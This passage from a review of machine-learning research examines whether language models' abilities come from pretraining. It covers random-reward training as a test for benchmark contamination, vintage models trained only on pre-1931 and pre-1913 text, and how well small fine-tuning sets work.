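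Even this narrower conclusion assumes that random rewards would have brought out stored answers if there were any. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models almost never gained from spurious rewards, so the Olmo family may respond weakly to them whether or not a test has leaked. The prompt also matters, because much of Qwen's gain from random rewards only made up for a poor default prompt. The RL-Zero team found a good prompt before training, so random rewards had less room to improve performance in this way.

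Researchers could run a positive control by adding a few hundred copies of a test to the mid-training mix, confirming that the model had memorized it, and then training the model with the random rewards. If the score rose, the flat result on the original model would be much more informative.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the opposite case, in which a leak is practically impossible. They used a program to generate 1,000 arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. They applied the same 500 updates to checkpoints from different stages of a model's development. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

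| Checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards (two runs) | Random rewards (mean of eight runs) | Random runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| End of pretraining | 15.5 | 93.5, 90.5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Early mid-training | 18.0 | 27.0, 97.0 | 14.1 | 1 |
| End of mid-training | 30.0 | 100, 100 | 47.7 | 4 |

At the end of mid-training, half of the random-reward runs gained more than 10 points, and the best reached 90%. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains without any leaked questions, which makes them a much weaker test for contamination. Suppose a run on a leaked benchmark shows a gain 80% of the time. If only 5% of runs on clean benchmarks showed a gain, one gain would multiply the odds of a leak by 16. If half of them do, as in the last row, one gain multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and one run without a gain divides them by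 2.5.

The timing of the change points to mid-training. Mao and colleagues scanned OLMo 2 more closely, and none of their 200 random-reward runs from its pretraining checkpoints finished at 50% or higher. Of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 did, including four from a checkpoint only 5 billion tokens into the stage. Mao and colleagues suggest that by this point a model has begun to bring its knowledge together and can improve without being told which answers are right. A simpler possibility is that the model had already practiced such tasks on data introduced in mid-training. Mid-training also changes the learning rate, and separating these explanations would require retraining without the mathematical data.

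Much of the improvement may be in how the model ends its answers. Some untrained models answered the question, then made up another and answered it too, so the grader could pick up the wrong number. When the researchers cut off each response at the first sign of a new question, the score for the end-of-pretraining checkpoint rose from 15.5% to 53% without any training. All 15 successful OLMo 2 runs fell below 50% when the grader accepted only the requested answer format. Continued training with random rewards often undid the gains.

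Other results are evidence against two of the explanations proposed for Qwen. In an early set of 55 runs, the clipping rule was never triggered, yet some runs still improved. Chen and colleagues had argued that stronger models are more likely to gain because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by chance. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint wrote the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. This difference must come from what the checkpoints had already learned.

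In one experiment, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. When a mathematics instruction still surrounded the tokens, the last OLMo 2 mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%, although only four of 32 runs gained more than 10 points and eight fell to 5% or less. Without the instruction, scores barely changed. The training text contained no problems to solve, so the gains in those four runs must have come from something already in the model.

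The correct-reward results come closest here to repeating the small-data experiments on a model whose training data are known. With 800 problems, an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training rose above 90%. This supports the origin claim for simple arithmetic, at least in that mid-training wasn't necessary. However, the corrected starting score of 53% suggests that about half of the apparent gain came from learning to end responses properly. The same program generated both the training and test problems, so the model may also have learned that program's patterns.

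### A model trained on text from before 1931

Removing traces from a modern corpus still leaves forum answers, textbooks and code. Vintage models exclude much more because they are trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages.

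The twin did better than talkie on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were close on basic language understanding and numeracy. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors. In the team's separate experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So a low score for talkie doesn't necessarily mean that the ability being tested requires modern text.

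The team used HumanEval to test whether a model with no knowledge of computers could learn to program. They tested vintage models of different sizes and their modern twins, giving each model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their twins, but the number they solved grew slowly with model size.

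Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies might also make the right one-character change by luck in 100 attempts.

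The cutoff is not perfect. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The team's description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction" is therefore too strong. A misdated journal could also include computer code, but a few such pages would be unlikely to teach a model much programming.

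### Fixing software without having read code

In May 2026, Ricardo Olmedo, who publishes models under the name ricdomolm, fine-tuned both base models to repair software, using 100,000 trajectories (step-by-step records of an AI agent working on a bug). He then tested them on the 446 tasks with working test environments in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories. He reports that the vintage model resolved an average of 4.48% of the issues over five test runs (*talkie-1930-coder*) and the twin an average of 5.75% over three (*talkie-web-coder*).

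The vintage model resolved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 issues across its test runs, and the twin resolved 31, 23 and 23. Their averages, 20 and about 25.7, differ by about 1.9 standard errors if we count only the variation between test runs, which is too little to establish a difference with so few runs. Olmedo also fine-tuned each model only once, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if he repeated the training.

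The result shows that a model can reach this low level of performance without having read code in pretraining. This is evidence against assuming that every ability a model shows after fine-tuning was latent. Before fine-tuning, talkie could do little more than adapt examples in its prompt, and a model pretrained on text from 1930 or earlier can hardly have had a latent ability to repair Python repositories. Most of the skill must have come from the trajectories, perhaps with help from more general abilities such as following a text and copying a pattern.

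The claim about small training sets doesn't apply to talkie, which was trained on 100,000 trajectories. An earlier project, *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025), used 400,000 trajectories with about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's trajectories were of similar length, they came to around 1.4 billion tokens, more than 300 times the estimated size of LIMO's training set. Neither model card includes the claim that 250 examples were enough for talkie to solve its first issue. Both give results only for a checkpoint near the end of training on the full set.

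The near-tie also does not show that code in pretraining is unimportant. FineWeb is general web text with some code in it, so the twin is a poor stand-in for a current base model. In the mini-coder project, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters resolved 18.6% and 26.8% of issues after fine-tuning, despite being much smaller than talkie. The comparison is rough because they had four times as many trajectories and a slightly different set of tasks, but a gap this large suggests that the Qwen models' earlier training contributed a great deal. Before Olmedo fine-tuned it, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model resolved 4.0%, about the same as talkie after fine-tuning.

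Two experiments would make the talkie result easier to interpret. One is to train a model with random starting weights on the same trajectories. If it also resolved about 4% of the issues, pretraining on old books would have contributed nothing measurable. The other is to fine-tune both original models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories and see how many each needs before it begins to solve issues. If the twin needed far fewer, its pretraining would have given it an advantage that the final scores don't show.

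### A thousand examples from before 1913

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a later vintage model in Classical Chinese, which its developers intend partly for research on knowledge cutoffs. Of these later models, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters, is the most useful for questions about small training sets. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, then repeated LIMA's experiment on it.

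The TypewriterLM team's version of LIMA's training set has about 1,000 examples. To keep out modern knowledge, the team limited each response to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote instructions to match the responses, and people checked them. The team also made a set of 287,860 examples, for which TypewriterLM itself generated the instructions.

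One test asked the models about historical events. The table gives the percentage of the 576 events from before the cutoff for which each version gave correct information that was not in the question, and the percentage for which it also gave the right year.

| Fine-tuning examples | Correct information | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| About 1,000 | 20.5 | 3.6 |
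| 287,860 | 20.3 | 6.2 |

Tuning on a thousand examples more than tripled the first figure, and tuning on nearly 300 times as many raised it no further. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the model tuned on the small set gave correct information about only 0.3% of events from after the cutoff. The thousand examples are also very unlikely to have taught it about 80 more events. It had evidently learned these facts from old books, and the small set taught it to produce them when asked. For factual recall, this supports both the small-set claim and the origin claim in a model whose pretraining included no chatbot transcripts or modern instruction data.

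The corpus did contain questions and answers, however, in court proceedings, parliamentary debates and a collection of dialogues. Some of the team's multi-turn examples came from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine by question and answer.

Recalling a fact on request is also a more modest ability than solving a competition problem. On general instructions, the version with a thousand examples won 46.5% of comparisons against GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model whose developer had tuned it on answers from modern AI models. On a stricter test of exact instructions, such as limits on length or format, the thousand-example version did significantly worse than the chat version of talkie on all four measures, while the version with 287,860 examples did significantly worse on only one.
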